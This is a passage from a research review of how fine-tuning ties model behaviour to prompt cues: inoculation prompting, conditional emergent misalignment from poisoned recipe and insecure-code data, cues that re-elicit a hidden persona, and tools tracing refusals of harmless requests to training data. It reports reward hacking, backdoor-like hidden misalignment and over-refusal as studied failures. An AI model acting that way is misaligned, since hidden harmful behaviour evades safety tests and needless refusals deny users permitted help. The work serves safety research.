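The best evidence about constant prompts comes from inoculation prompting, which uses them deliberately. During training, developers add a prompt that asks for an unwanted trait, and they remove it afterwards. As a result, the model learns the trait less generally. Two groups introduced the technique independently.

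Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary training taught it both habits. When they put "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example and left it out at test time, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. They also tried the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment, which is broad harmful behaviour after fine-tuning on narrow data, and it prevented most of the broad harm.

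*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different problem, that flawed training data often teach a useful skill and a bad habit together. In one of the paper's four settings, the user's guess was correct for every maths problem, so a model could learn either to solve the problem or to agree with the user. Asking for the bad habit during training made the model learn less of it, with little loss of the skill.

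An extension of the toy model shows why this could work. Suppose a wanted and an unwanted trait both start at log-odds of −4 (2%), and training raises both to 4 (98%). If an irrelevant prompt is present throughout training, the rise of 8 splits evenly between the shared weight and the prompt's weight, so each trait appears 50% of the time once the prompt is removed. Suppose the prompt is instead an instruction to show the unwanted trait, which by itself raises that trait's log-odds to 2. Training then adds only 2 more, half of it to the shared weight, so the unwanted trait appears 5% of the time without the prompt. The wanted trait still drops to 50%, because the instruction doesn't raise its starting log-odds.

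*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) gives the idea a general form. Let π₀ be the model before training, C₀ a neutral prompt and Cₛ the inoculation prompt. The score

A(x, y) = log π₀(y | x, Cₛ) − log π₀(y | x, C₀)

measures how much more likely the inoculation prompt makes response y to request x. If training under the neutral prompt has to supply a reward r(x, y) to produce the demonstrated responses, training under the inoculation prompt has to supply only r(x, y) − βA(x, y), where β sets the scale. The prompt already accounts for the rest.

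As this predicts, Wichers and colleagues found that prompts which drew more of the unwanted behaviour from the model before training generally worked better as inoculations, although the correlation was noisy. With a base model that followed instructions poorly, some prompts worked without eliciting the behaviour at all.

Tan and colleagues tested the role of a prompt's meaning by training Qwen2.5-7B in two stages. They first trained it to answer in Spanish when the system prompt was "You are Bob." and in capitals when it was "You are Alice." They then trained it on capitalised Spanish answers under one of these prompts. The Bob prompt limited the learning of Spanish about as well as an explicit request for Spanish. It had no such effect on the model before the first stage, so the effect came from the association learned in that stage. The Alice prompt had a similar but weaker effect.

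Wichers and colleagues found that the technique sometimes made models more willing to comply with harmful requests, and that training for more epochs sometimes made it less effective. *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* reports that simple prompts did not cleanly reduce the misalignment that resulted from training on realistic examples of reward hacking (gaming the measure of success).

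### Controls with irrelevant prompts

An inoculation prompt is also a fixed prompt, so part of its effect might not depend on its meaning. Riché and Warncke set out to measure that part. They distinguish inoculation, which targets the trait the prompt describes, from conditionalization, in which learned traits come to depend on a cue. Any fixed pattern can cause conditionalization, which can affect wanted and unwanted traits alike.

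To separate the two, they trained models with prompts that had no connection to the data, such as "Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise" or a description of a perfume designer in New York. They also replaced the single inoculation prompt with thousands of rephrasings. They applied these controls to seven setups from the work of Tan and colleagues and Wichers and colleagues:

- Trait distillation used about 10,000 instructions with answers that combined two styles, such as French and playful.
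- Another setup repeated the maths answers in Spanish and capitals.
- Three setups used bad medical advice, insecure code and reward hacking. The wanted trait was the narrow behaviour in the data, and the unwanted one was emergent misalignment.
- MBPP consists of short Python problems, here with solutions that cheat on the tests.
- Change My View used replies from an online debate forum, with persuasiveness as the wanted trait and toxicity as the unwanted one.

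Riché and Warncke graded the strength of the evidence for each effect.

| Setup | Irrelevant prompts suppressed some traits | Rephrasing restored some of the wanted trait | Inoculation prompts reduced both traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trait distillation | strong | strong | strong |
| Spanish and capitals | no, transfer improved | strong | strong |
| Bad medical advice | moderate | strong | strong |
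| Insecure code | moderate | strong | strong |
| Reward hacking | moderate | strong | strong |
| MBPP | inconclusive | inconclusive | inconclusive |
| Change My View | moderate | inconclusive | moderate |

In a few experiments, an irrelevant prompt reduced a trait as much as a real inoculation prompt did. The toy model predicts this effect for any constant cue. But irrelevant prompts did not affect all traits equally. When a model was trained on insecure code, one of these prompts significantly reduced emergent misalignment, but the model still learned to write insecure code.

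In the comments on the post, Riché suggests that conditionalization may weaken the downstream effects of training before it weakens the behaviour the examples directly show. The toy model cannot represent this because it treats every trait separately. If so, a fixed prompt in safety training could leave the trained refusals intact while reducing how much the training generalizes to other kinds of safe behaviour.

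The results for Spanish and capitals contradict the toy model. Training with irrelevant prompts made both habits more common on general chat questions but made no difference on maths questions, where both were already close to their maximum. Riché and Warncke call the improvement surprising and do not explain it.

Earlier experiments also found less effect from irrelevant prompts. Wichers and colleagues report that such prompts had a much smaller effect than real inoculation prompts. When Tan and colleagues trained on insecure code, neither a meaningless string nor a placebo that resembled a working prompt but did not mention coding errors prevented emergent misalignment. The disagreement may be partly because Riché and Warncke used weaker models.

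The strength of inoculation may also depend on how the training loss is computed. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) reports that inoculation suppressed accompanying traits more strongly when the loss covered the prompt as well as the answer. In their GPT-4.1 experiments, Tan and colleagues computed the loss on the answer alone.

The MBPP results were inconclusive because the models showed no statistically significant emergent misalignment. They also exposed a different problem, which is that a model learns almost nothing, good or bad, if the prompt already makes it give the demonstrated answers, because the loss can hardly fall. In the toy model, this corresponds to a prompt that raises both traits to 4 before training begins. Riché and Warncke suspect that some of the prompts in the medical, code and reward-hacking setups worked partly this way.

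Fixed prompts can also strengthen the transfer of a safety-relevant trait, depending on what they ask for. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) trained models to admit factual errors and tested whether they would also admit to hidden objectives. A training prompt that told the model to admit factual errors reduced this transfer, while one that described a character of uncompromising honesty increased it. The narrow prompt's effect fits the inoculation account, since the prompt asked for exactly the behaviour in the data and so left the model less to learn. But the broad prompt also asked for honesty, so on that account it should have reduced transfer too.

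### Rephrased and matching prompts

The toy model also predicts what rephrasing should do. Return to the version with a total rise of 6, and let N phrasings appear equally often, each with its own cue weight. The shared weight receives updates from every example, but each cue weight receives them from only one example in N. At the end of training,

w = 6N / (N + 1)

With one phrasing, w is 3, as before. With ten, it is about 5.5, and the model is 97% safe without any of them. But phrasings of the same instruction also have common features, such as their meaning or the markers that enclose a system prompt. If the model treats these features as one more constant cue, training strengthens that cue as much as the shared weight. Even with thousands of phrasings, w then stays near 3 and safety without a prompt is about 73%. Riché and Warncke warn that behaviour can become tied to those markers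 even when the system prompt's content varies, and to a lesser extent to a shared meaning.

In trait distillation, rephrasing the inoculation prompt in many ways worked almost ideally. A single prompt against capitals nearly eliminated French, the wanted trait, as well. With many phrasings, French returned while capitals stayed suppressed. In most other setups, the unwanted trait also returned. For insecure code, rephrasing removed inoculation's reduction in emergent misalignment, and for reward hacking it removed most of it.

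A prompt that strongly elicits the unwanted trait should keep most of its effect after rephrasing, because the trait remains unsurprising under every phrasing. In the toy example with two traits, rephrasing would raise the unwanted trait only from 5% to about 12%, while almost fully restoring the wanted one. The larger rebounds suggest that the original prompts worked mainly as constant cues.

Later experiments fit this reading. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that prompts intended to inoculate against emergent misalignment often failed to elicit it, or even the narrow harmful behaviour, from the untrained model, probably because the model refused. However, rephrasing may also slow genuine inoculation, and Riché and Warncke could not say how much of the rebound came from each cause.

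Even the choice between two generic prompts made a difference. Qwen2.5's default system prompt is a sentence naming the model and its maker, followed by "You are a helpful assistant." Riché and Warncke trained models on insecure code or reward hacking with this default prompt. When they tested with only the last sentence, they found substantially less emergent misalignment than when they used the same prompt for training and testing. In the medical setup, too, misalignment was highest when the training and test prompts matched. The pattern was weak for Change My View and mostly absent for Spanish and capitals.

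A safety test that uses the training prompt can therefore overstate how safe the model is without that prompt. Training methods are also harder to compare if only one of them adds a prompt that the test lacks, because only that method's model then faces a change of prompt. Riché and Warncke recommend using three independent system prompts, one for the baseline, one for the intervention and one for the test, so that both models face a comparable change.

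They think inoculation prompting that works well mainly has a genuine effect on the unwanted trait, so conditionalization does not fully explain it. They also think earlier results are right about the direction of the effects, even if some effects are smaller than they appeared. Their own evidence is limited because each point in their plots comes from one training run, so they could not measure how much results vary by chance, and because the traits were often correlated with each other.

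It is also unclear whether more data would make the problem worse. In trait distillation, changing the prompt caused more suppression when the dataset was larger, but for Spanish and capitals there was no clear trend. In the toy model, longer training widens the gap in log-odds between contexts with and without the cue, but it never makes behaviour without the cue worse.

### Prompts that bring the trait back

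If a model has learned to associate a trait with a cue, prompts that resemble the cue may also elicit the trait. Tan and colleagues found that "You write secure code" could still elicit emergent misalignment from models inoculated against it, and Dubiński and colleagues saw a similar effect from a prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless character. One commenter on Riché and Warncke's post pointed out that an irrelevant training prompt may also become such a cue. Researchers who use an irrelevant prompt as a control should therefore also test the model with that prompt present.

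These tests need a comparison with the model before fine-tuning, because a prompt that asks for evil behaviour may produce some in any model. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) includes this comparison. Researchers taught a model an invented token that marked a kind of quarantine, then included the token in prompts while training the model on risky advice. Afterwards, prompts that merely resembled the training prompts increased misalignment. Before the training on risky advice, the neutral prompt and the three prompts with cues had all produced the same misalignment rates, 0% on questions like the training data and 2% on others, so the cues' effect came from the fine-tuning.

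The paper concludes that the learned boundary depends more on the token than on its meaning in context, because prompts that negated the instruction often still elicited misalignment. But English synonyms for the token often elicited it too, which suggests that related meanings also matter. Both effects varied widely between training runs.

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared a model's internal state just before it answered a test prompt with its state in the inoculated training context. The closer the two states were, the more strongly the prompt brought back the suppressed behaviour. This measure predicted the return better than similarity of words or of text embeddings (numerical summaries of meaning). A cue in the toy model's sense may thus be a region of internal states that many differently worded prompts can reach. The evidence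 is correlational, so it does not show that the similarity causes the return, and it covers only two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models of two sizes.

### Showing the model what to do without the prompt

The toy model suggests adding examples that lack the constant prompt and show the behaviour people want without it. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) tested this remedy with a method called stratified inoculation prompting. In an August 2026 post on the project, Dymkiewicz and colleagues attribute both problems of ordinary inoculation to a lack of contrast. If every example has the same prompt, nothing shows that the wanted trait should persist without it or that the unwanted trait should disappear under other prompts.

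In their data, 95% of the examples were mixed, showing both traits, and 5% were clean, showing only the wanted one. They kept the inoculation prompt on the mixed examples and paired the clean ones with neutral prompts, unrelated facts, requests for the opposite of the unwanted trait, and explicit rejections of the inoculation prompt. They repeated the clean examples until these made up 25% of the training.

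The experiments covered six combinations of model and traits, with models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and three training runs per combination. In all six, when prompts did not ask for the unwanted trait, the models showed it less often than they did after ordinary inoculation. On average, they also kept more of the wanted trait. Repeating the clean examples under the inoculation prompt helped less, so the change of prompt itself contributed to the improvement.

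Giving all the clean examples the same helpful-assistant prompt, without repeating the examples, produced better average results on both traits than ordinary inoculation. Diverse prompts reduced the unwanted trait further. When the unwanted trait was a poetic style, however, it leaked more with the single prompt than with ordinary inoculation, and diverse prompts did better than the single one. A single neutral prompt shows the model only one context where the trait should be absent, and that prompt can itself become a cue.

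Stratified inoculation deliberately teaches the model to show the unwanted trait under the inoculation prompt rather than removing the trait, so that exact prompt still elicits it. Adding clean answers under the inoculation prompt made the trait less frequent there, roughly in proportion to the share of mixed answers that remained. Mistakenly placing mixed examples under ordinary prompts was much more harmful, because it taught the model to show the unwanted trait by default.

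A smaller experiment resembles the row of the toy table in which cue-free examples repeat the starting behaviour. The wanted trait was answering in French, and the unwanted one was writing in capitals. The researchers replaced the clean French answers with ordinary answers that showed neither trait. Without the inoculation prompt, the model still rarely wrote in capitals, but it also answered in French only about as often as before training, even though most of the training examples were in French. Training with the clean French answers preserved much more of the French.

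## How mixed training data teaches a condition

Contrast data reward a model for tying its behaviour to a cue, and a short calculation shows how the condition develops during training. Suppose a share q of the examples contain a cue and show harmful answers, and the rest lack it and show harmless ones. Let p₁ be the probability of a harmful answer with the cue and p₀ the probability without it. In the toy model of the previous section, an average training step raises the cue's own weight in proportion to

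q(1 − p₁)

and changes the shared weight in proportion to

q(1 − p₁) − (1 − q)p₀

If q is 0.2 and both probabilities start at 1%, these come to 0.198 and 0.190. At first, harmful behaviour spreads to contexts without the cue almost as fast as the cue gains influence, because the model already answers the harmless examples correctly, so they produce little correction. The correction grows as harmful answers become more common. In this example, p₀ peaks at about 8% and then falls, while the cue weight keeps growing. With enough training, the model is almost always harmful with the cue and almost never without it. Changing q affects only how fast the model reaches this state.

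The training data do not determine how broad the harmful behaviour will be when the cue appears with an unrelated question. If it is broad, the model has conditional misalignment, a form of emergent misalignment that appears only when the prompt contains cues from the harmful training data.

### Poison only in the fish recipes

The recipe dataset of Dubiński and colleagues is a clean example because its harmful and harmless parts differ only in the type of dish. A request for baked cod, for instance, gets an ordinary recipe with crushed oleander leaves added. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixes with 10%, 20% and 30% poisonous recipes, then asked the models eight open questions often used to detect emergent misalignment, each in an ordinary and a sea-themed version. They discarded answers that were recipes so that a poisoned dish would not count as broad misalignment.

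After training on the 20% mix, GPT-4o gave no harmful answers to the ordinary questions. It gave harmful answers 4.3% of the time when asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, 1.4% when choosing historical guests for a seafood dinner, and 8.7% when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Its score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, did not fall.

Misalignment depended less on the cue in GPT-4.1, which gave harmful answers to several ordinary questions without the cue even when poisonous recipes made up only 10% of the training data. It gave more of these answers at 30%.

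In *ContextLift*, Mai and Kaczér (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on the 20% mix. Misalignment was 5.4% without a cue, 17.8% with a sea-themed cue and 25.3% after a sentence about cooking. The cooking cue had the larger effect even though four fifths of the recipes were safe. Every training example was a recipe, so cooking was always present, and the model seems to have tied some of its harmful behaviour to the whole training context rather than to fish.

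### Insecure code among ordinary chat

In a second experiment, Dubiński and colleagues mixed two datasets that differed in both subject and format. The harmful dataset contained coding requests answered with insecure code, without any warning. The harmless one contained chat requests with helpful answers from GPT-4.1. At test time, some questions came with the coding prompt mentioned earlier, an instruction to format answers as a Python string.

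| Test condition | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No coding prompt, mixes with up to 90% insecure code | below 0.4% | below 2.1% |
| Coding prompt, 20% insecure code | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| Coding prompt, 90% insecure code | 25.0% | 43.3% |

In GPT-4o, the misalignment rate with the coding prompt rose by less than 3 percentage points as the share of insecure code went from 20% to 90%. The toy model predicts this small change because each kind of example determines the behaviour in its own context. GPT-4.1 fits the prediction less well. On some questions, misalignment peaked at an intermediate share and then fell, which the toy model doesn't explain. The fall was probably not chance, because the researchers trained six models at each of three shares and the confidence intervals for the peak and trough did not overlap.

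Other coding contexts also worked as cues. Templates for a web application or a Python variable had the largest effects, while a note that the user was a professional Python programmer had a smaller one. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed the same pattern with insecure code. It also showed the pattern with bad security advice, where the cue was a request to explain things as if to a complete beginner. Mai and Kaczér could not reproduce the insecure-code result on Qwen2.5-7B, but that model showed little misalignment even after training on insecure code alone, so there was little misalignment for a cue to restore.

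A coverage gap in the harmless data could explain part of these results. Those examples were all chat, so they might have corrected the model's behaviour in chat without changing what it had learned from the harmful data to do around code. The programmer note had a weaker effect than the code template, which fits this account because the note is less like the training prompts. But even when harmless chat was only 10% of the data, it nearly eliminated misalignment in ordinary conversation, and one short system prompt brought misalignment back in a quarter of GPT-4o's answers. We would expect such a small change to have a large effect if the model had learned a condition.

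Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning both shifts a model's overall tendencies and teaches it behaviour that depends on features of the training context. Mixing in harmless data reduces the overall shift but does not necessarily remove the context-dependent behaviour. The researchers compare the result to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger activates, except that here it is unintentional.

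### Harmless training afterwards

Developers may also discover bad behaviour after training and try to correct it with more good data. Dubiński and colleagues simulated this in the experiment described earlier, where they trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on harmless chat. Misalignment fell as the number of chat examples rose from 100 to 10,000. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 followed the same pattern, in DeepSeek's case even after about 43,000 examples, and a different source of harmless data gave similar results.

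The remaining effect in GPT-4o was small. The models from three training runs each answered eight questions 100 times, for a total of 2,400 answers. The 0.41% reported earlier is therefore about ten harmful answers, compared with one to three without the coding prompt.

A rough calculation suggests that the harmless training did not create this dependence on code. According to Dubiński and colleagues, GPT-4o trained only on insecure code gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and 65% when the prompt evoked coding, a difference of about 2 in log-odds. After 10,000 harmless examples the difference was similar, between 1.4 and 2.3 depending on the baseline. Harmless training reduced the log-odds of misalignment by about 6 both with and without a coding cue, so by this measure it transferred almost completely. These figures are approximate because the two comparisons used different coding cues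 and the second involves very few harmful answers.

When the researchers mixed the data instead, the same coding prompt had a much larger effect. With 20% insecure code, it raised GPT-4o's misalignment from below 0.4% to 22.3%, an increase of at least 4.2 in log-odds. This supports the idea that showing both behaviours during the same training strengthens the condition. Training on harmless data afterwards hid a weaker condition by making harmful answers rare everywhere.

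### Prompts that mean the opposite

Inoculation prompting can create a similar split, because the model learns the unwanted behaviour under a particular prompt. Dubiński and colleagues trained eight copies of GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The models gave harmful answers under some benign system prompts, such as one describing a maximally truth-seeking AI. Neither the original GPT-4.1 nor models trained on secure code did so.

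Varying the wording of the requests did not prevent a model from learning a condition. In another dataset, users asked in many phrasings for insecure code for legitimate educational purposes. GPT-4.1 trained on this dataset gave almost no harmful answers to ordinary questions, but 7.1% of its answers were harmful when the questions were framed as part of a class. For GPT-4o, that rate was 0.3%.

One dataset already contained a trigger. It mixed about 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography, all to questions with a distinctive formatting instruction. Models trained on this data called themselves Hitler 31% of the time when the test question had the same formatting. Adding the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training mostly stopped nine of ten models from doing this when they were tested without the prompt. When tested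 with it, those nine called themselves Hitler almost every time. They also did so at substantial rates when told the opposite, never to adopt unexpected characters.

"When roleplaying, be funny!" also brought the persona back, at rates from 0% to 90% depending on the model. But the same prompt raised the rate from 31% to 69% in models trained without inoculation, so inoculation can't account for all of its effect. A different inoculation prompt, about a well-known person of the twentieth century, produced a much narrower condition: the persona returned only under prompts very close to the original. An opposite prompt can therefore act as a cue, but it doesn't always. Similarity in internal states predicts which prompts will act as cues better than similarity in wording does. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* reports that internal-state similarity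 had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the return of misalignment in the 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.67 for text embeddings.

### The model's own answers and reasoning

In most of these experiments, the training answers came from a different model. Dubiński and colleagues tested whether training a model on its own answers creates a weaker condition. They used a system prompt to instruct two models to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, then trained each model on both sets of answers under that prompt. They discarded any answer containing a word beginning with "a", so that even a model trained on its own answers had something to learn.

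With the training prompt present, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 11.6% of the time after training on its own answers and 21.6% after training on another model's. In a similar experiment, training a model on its own answers instead of another model's reduced the rate from 18.4% to 2.1% for DeepSeek-V3.1 but made little difference for Qwen3-32B, whose rates were 16.1% and 15.1%.

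The researchers then ranked answers from five models by how improbable they were under the model being trained. Across the first four of five levels, misalignment under the training prompt rose from 0.2% to 8.7% in DeepSeek and from 2.7% to 15.8% in Qwen. We would expect this if training has less to associate with a prompt that already elicits the answers. In two experiments where the request itself gave an educational reason for insecure code or bad security advice, training GPT-4.1 on its own answers eliminated the conditional misalignment.

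Training on reasoning traces, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, helped only some models. Training DeepSeek on another model's answers and reasoning reduced the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. When the researchers removed the reasoning and trained on only the answers that followed it, the rate still fell to 6.3%, so most of the reduction did not require the reasoning text. In Qwen3-32B, training with reasoning gave a rate of 17.0%, no better than training without it.

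### What ordinary safety tests miss

A safety test of ordinary chat questions resembles the harmless part of the training data, so it measures the model on the kind of prompt where training taught it to behave well. Suppose a model gives harmful answers 22% of the time when a prompt contains a certain cue and never otherwise, and one prompt in 1,000 contains the cue. A test of 800 prompts would then find no harmful answers about 84% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the testers would need about 13,600 prompts, or about a dozen if they deliberately added the cue to each.

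Testers have to know which cue to add. Developers can look for formats and topics common in doubtful parts of their training data, but outsiders usually can't. Dubiński and colleagues recommend broader evaluations but doubt that these would reliably find unknown cues. Tests also need to differ from safety training in more than subject. In another laboratory's study, which Dubiński and colleagues mention, misalignment disappeared from chat tests after reinforcement learning from human feedback but persisted in agentic tests.

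### Adding harmless examples with the cue

If a model learns a condition because a cue appears only with harmful answers, harmless examples with the same cue should weaken it. Mai and Kaczér tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B on bad security, legal or medical advice and adding harmless examples equal to 20% of that data. With generic harmless examples, misalignment on ordinary questions fell from 34–38% to 2–6%, but it returned when a sentence about the domain came before the question. For example, a user might mention changing the company's administrator passwords and then ask how to make a quick buck.

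The ContextLift method replaces half of the harmless examples with copies of the other half. Each copy keeps the same answer but has an added sentence taken from one of the prompts in the fine-tuning data. The table gives the rate of misaligned answers when the question came with a sentence about the domain.

| Harmless examples added | Security | Legal | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic examples | 18.9% | 41.9% | 58.2% |
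| Half replaced by plain copies | 22.1% | 39.8% | 59.1% |
| Copies with an everyday sentence | 6.0% | 15.3% | 22.3% |
| Copies with a sentence from the fine-tuning prompts | 2.6% | 6.1% | 12.8% |

The everyday sentences helped a surprising amount, given that they had nothing to do with the harmful domain. The added examples probably taught the model to answer the question and not react to the remark before it. In most of the misaligned answers that remained after ContextLift, the model gave bad advice about the remark instead of answering the question. The cue was probably not just the presence of a remark, since with generic data, everyday remarks caused little misalignment at test time, except in the medical model.

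When asked directly about the domain, every model still gave bad advice in over 90% of cases. ContextLift therefore left the harmful behaviour in place but changed what it depended on, from an incidental mention of the subject to the request itself.

These results support a learned condition, because the amount of data stayed the same and only the added sentence changed. However, the new examples also extended harmless training to prompts that look more like the test, so an improvement alone doesn't show which explanation is correct.

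A lack of contrast can cause the opposite problem, in which a behaviour spreads too far. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained four models on advice that was appropriate where it was given, such as keeping and sharing research data. On questions about sensitive data, such as what an app should do with its users' information, the rate of bad advice rose from 0.2–2.4% to 11.9–31.2%. Good examples from the affected domain helped, but general safety examples did not help reliably, even when they outnumbered the training examples four to one. The models needed to learn a condition, but the training data had no examples of where the behaviour should stop.

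### Searching for accidental conditions

The researchers who ran these experiments built or chose their datasets to study such effects. Murray and colleagues instead looked for conditions that developers had created by accident. Their first tool, SURF (Surfacing Unintended Response Failures), searches for prompts that make a model use a normal behaviour in the wrong context. It needs only the model's responses, so it works on commercial models.

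A user describes the failure to look for, such as contradicting a true statement. SURF then draws up to five attributes from a large list, such as "the query is in Russian" or "the query uses formal vocabulary", and a language model writes a prompt that has all of them. The tested model responds, and a judge model scores the failure from 0 to 100. SURF keeps the highest-scoring prompts and gives each attribute a the weight

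w(a) = Σ sⱼ · 1[a ∈ Aⱼ]

where sⱼ is the score of saved prompt j, Aⱼ is the set of attributes used to write it, and the bracket equals 1 if a is in that set and 0 otherwise. If formal vocabulary appears in saved prompts with scores of 90 and 60, its weight is 150, and SURF draws it five times as often as an attribute with a weight of 30. A round typically produces 360 prompts. Murray and colleagues ran up to about 20 rounds, usually in 15 parallel searches because each one tends to settle on different kinds of prompt.

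The search found some odd failures. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to write a routine function for buying vouchers and warned that the request was probably illegal. GPT-5.1 responded to a list of plans for different kinds of weather by turning it into Python code. When a user wrote that they had accidentally locked their son in his room, Claude Opus 4.5 treated the message as a riddle.

The table shows what percentage of the 75 final prompts in each search produced the failure. "Analytic" means focusing on a task and ignoring other needs, such as the user's distress.

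| Model | Refusal of a harmless request | False rebuttal | Analytic | Unneeded code | Unneeded maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 52 | 12 | 28 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 39 | 91 | 15 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 9 | 39 | 32 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 100 | 23 | 63 | 0 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 | 13 | 12 | 88 | 12 | 8 |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 100 | 13 | 60 | 4 | 24 |
| Tülu 3 | 97 | 85 | 100 | 47 | 13 |

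The table gives failure rates on the 75 final prompts, which are fewer than 0.1% of the 108,000 that fifteen searches of 20 rounds produce, so it doesn't show how often models fail in ordinary use. A model could score 100% even if it failed on fewer than one in a thousand of the prompts that SURF tried, and those prompts already concentrate on its weaknesses. A low score is also hard to interpret, because the search may have missed prompts that cause failures. The attributes came from the training data of Tülu 3, an open model, which may have made that model's failures easier to find.

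However, the failures did not depend only on the prompts' exact wording. Murray and colleagues took the top 45 prompts from each of nine searches, rephrased each prompt 20 times, and sampled 100 responses to each version. Except in the maths search, average failure rates were generally in the tens of percent and only slightly lower than with the original wording.

Haiku's false rebuttals of simple sums are the clearest evidence of a learned condition. Asked "Is 2+5=7?", the model answered no in all 20 trials. It did the same for "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" but never for "Is it true that 2+5=7?" or "Is (2+5)=7?". Adding "(just checking)" only reduced the error rate to 85%. Similarly small changes in wording either eliminated the error or hardly affected it. Gaps in training coverage don't readily explain this, especially since the model evidently knew the sum. But the researchers found no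 simple rule that separated the wordings that caused the error from those that didn't, and they could not examine the training data.

Longer context often suppressed these failures. When Murray and colleagues added the system prompts that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, failure rates dropped considerably but not to zero. The instructions may have corrected the behaviour directly, or they may have made the prompts less like the short ones the model learned it from.

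### Tracing failures to the training data

Tracing a failure to its source requires access to the training data, so Murray and colleagues studied Tülu 3, which the research institute Ai2 built from Meta's Llama 3.1 and released with its full post-training data. Their second tool, TURF (Tracing Unintended Responses via Features), starts with a failed response and looks for the feature of the prompt that probably caused it.

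Before TURF traces any failures, a language model lists ten attributes of every training prompt and ten of every training response, and TURF groups similar prompt attributes into 25,000 clusters. To trace a failure, one judge describes the failed response without knowing what was wrong with it, and a second judge picks the response attributes most responsible for the failure. For each of these, TURF finds the 1,000 most similar response attributes in the training data and counts how often each prompt cluster occurs with them. Among the failed prompt's attributes, the one whose cluster has the highest count is the suspected trigger.

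For example, a user asked the model to explain mergesort, a sorting method, in ten words or fewer and without code, and got a long answer with code. Of the 1,000 matches, 847 came from prompts that mentioned a programming concept, 312 from prompts that mentioned Python and only 3 from prompts in Korean. The suspected trigger was the mention of a programming concept.

TURF also explained why Tülu 3 sometimes wrote code in response to formal language. The formal word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the model's training data, and 85% of those uses come from one coding dataset. Similarly, the data contained several refusals to give technical details of the iPhone 13, and Tülu 3 learned to refuse a range of harmless questions about that phone. It had apparently associated refusal with the product's name rather than with requests for confidential information.

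These counts don't prove that a feature caused a failure. TURF doesn't adjust them for how common a feature is in the training data, so a common feature can get a high count without causing anything. The researchers tested some triggers by adding them to new prompts. One maths dataset used the typesetting system LaTeX in 23% of its prompts, compared with 0.07% in the other maths sets. Many of its answers called a Python maths package that Tülu 3 can't run. Adding LaTeX to other maths problems, without changing their meaning, increased the model's use of this package by 50% and lowered its accuracy, because the model invented the package's results.

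In another test, the researchers reformatted 1,500 logic questions to match Tülu 3's data-extraction exercises. Tülu 3's answers became about 70% shorter and its accuracy fell by 14%. The results for Qwen2-7B, which had different training data, changed very little. These tests show that surface features control some of Tülu 3's behaviour, but they do not show which training examples caused this.

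### Changing the data

To establish the cause, Murray and colleagues trained new models on altered versions of the training data. Tülu 3's data include about 11,000 examples in which the model learns to challenge a user's mistaken assumptions. In about 250 of them, the user asks when someone invented something they didn't invent, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the model corrects the mistake. After training, Tülu 3 also denied true claims in this form, such as that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

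The researchers varied the number of these corrections and added different numbers of examples in which the model accepted a true claim. Removing corrections and adding accepted claims both made false denials less common. Every version of the model still rejected more than 90% of the false claims, so the extra examples had taught it to use its knowledge of who invented what, not to accept everything. Removing the entire set of 11,000 examples also reduced false denials, which suggests that the broader training in disagreement contributed to the habit.

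A second experiment helps rule out pretraining as the source. Tülu 3 often ends its solutions to two-part maths problems with the phrase "I hope it is correct". The phrase appears in over 100,000 training examples, including in the responses to 93% of prompts with two numbered parts. When the researchers deleted it from the data, the trained model never used it. When they varied the proportion of examples containing it, the model's use of the phrase varied accordingly. The model had learned roughly how often the phrase went with that type of problem.

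These experiments show that accidental patterns in fine-tuning data can make a model apply a behaviour in the wrong contexts. They cover only the supervised stage and mostly harmless habits, and the same cause has only been inferred for the commercial models. In Tülu 3, later reinforcement learning and training on preferences between responses did not reliably remove such patterns. They strengthened some and weakened others, in ways the researchers could not predict. The patterns appeared in versions of the model with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters.

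Tülu 3's false denials became less common when the question followed earlier conversation. This happened even when that conversation consisted of ten examples of the model rejecting claims about inventions, which one would expect to encourage false denials. The model had apparently learned the behaviour for short questions with no conversation before them. If refusals learned from short chats depend on the same condition, a long agentic prompt could weaken them even before the model has any tools.

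## What makes a trained behaviour spread or stay local

The same kind of fine-tuning can tie a behaviour to a cue or spread it to contexts absent from the training data. Fixed prompts and mixed data can keep a learned behaviour local, yet training on bad medical advice alone can make a model give harmful answers on almost any subject. One explanation for the spread is that training favours simple rules, and a rule with a condition is usually more complicated than the same rule without one.

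### The cost of a condition

The minimum description length principle makes this idea precise. It judges a rule by how many bits it takes to describe the rule and then to describe the training data with the rule's help. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, show that the best rule p minimises

L(p) + N · D(p)

where L(p) is the length of the rule's description, N is the number of training examples and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per example that the rule's errors cost.

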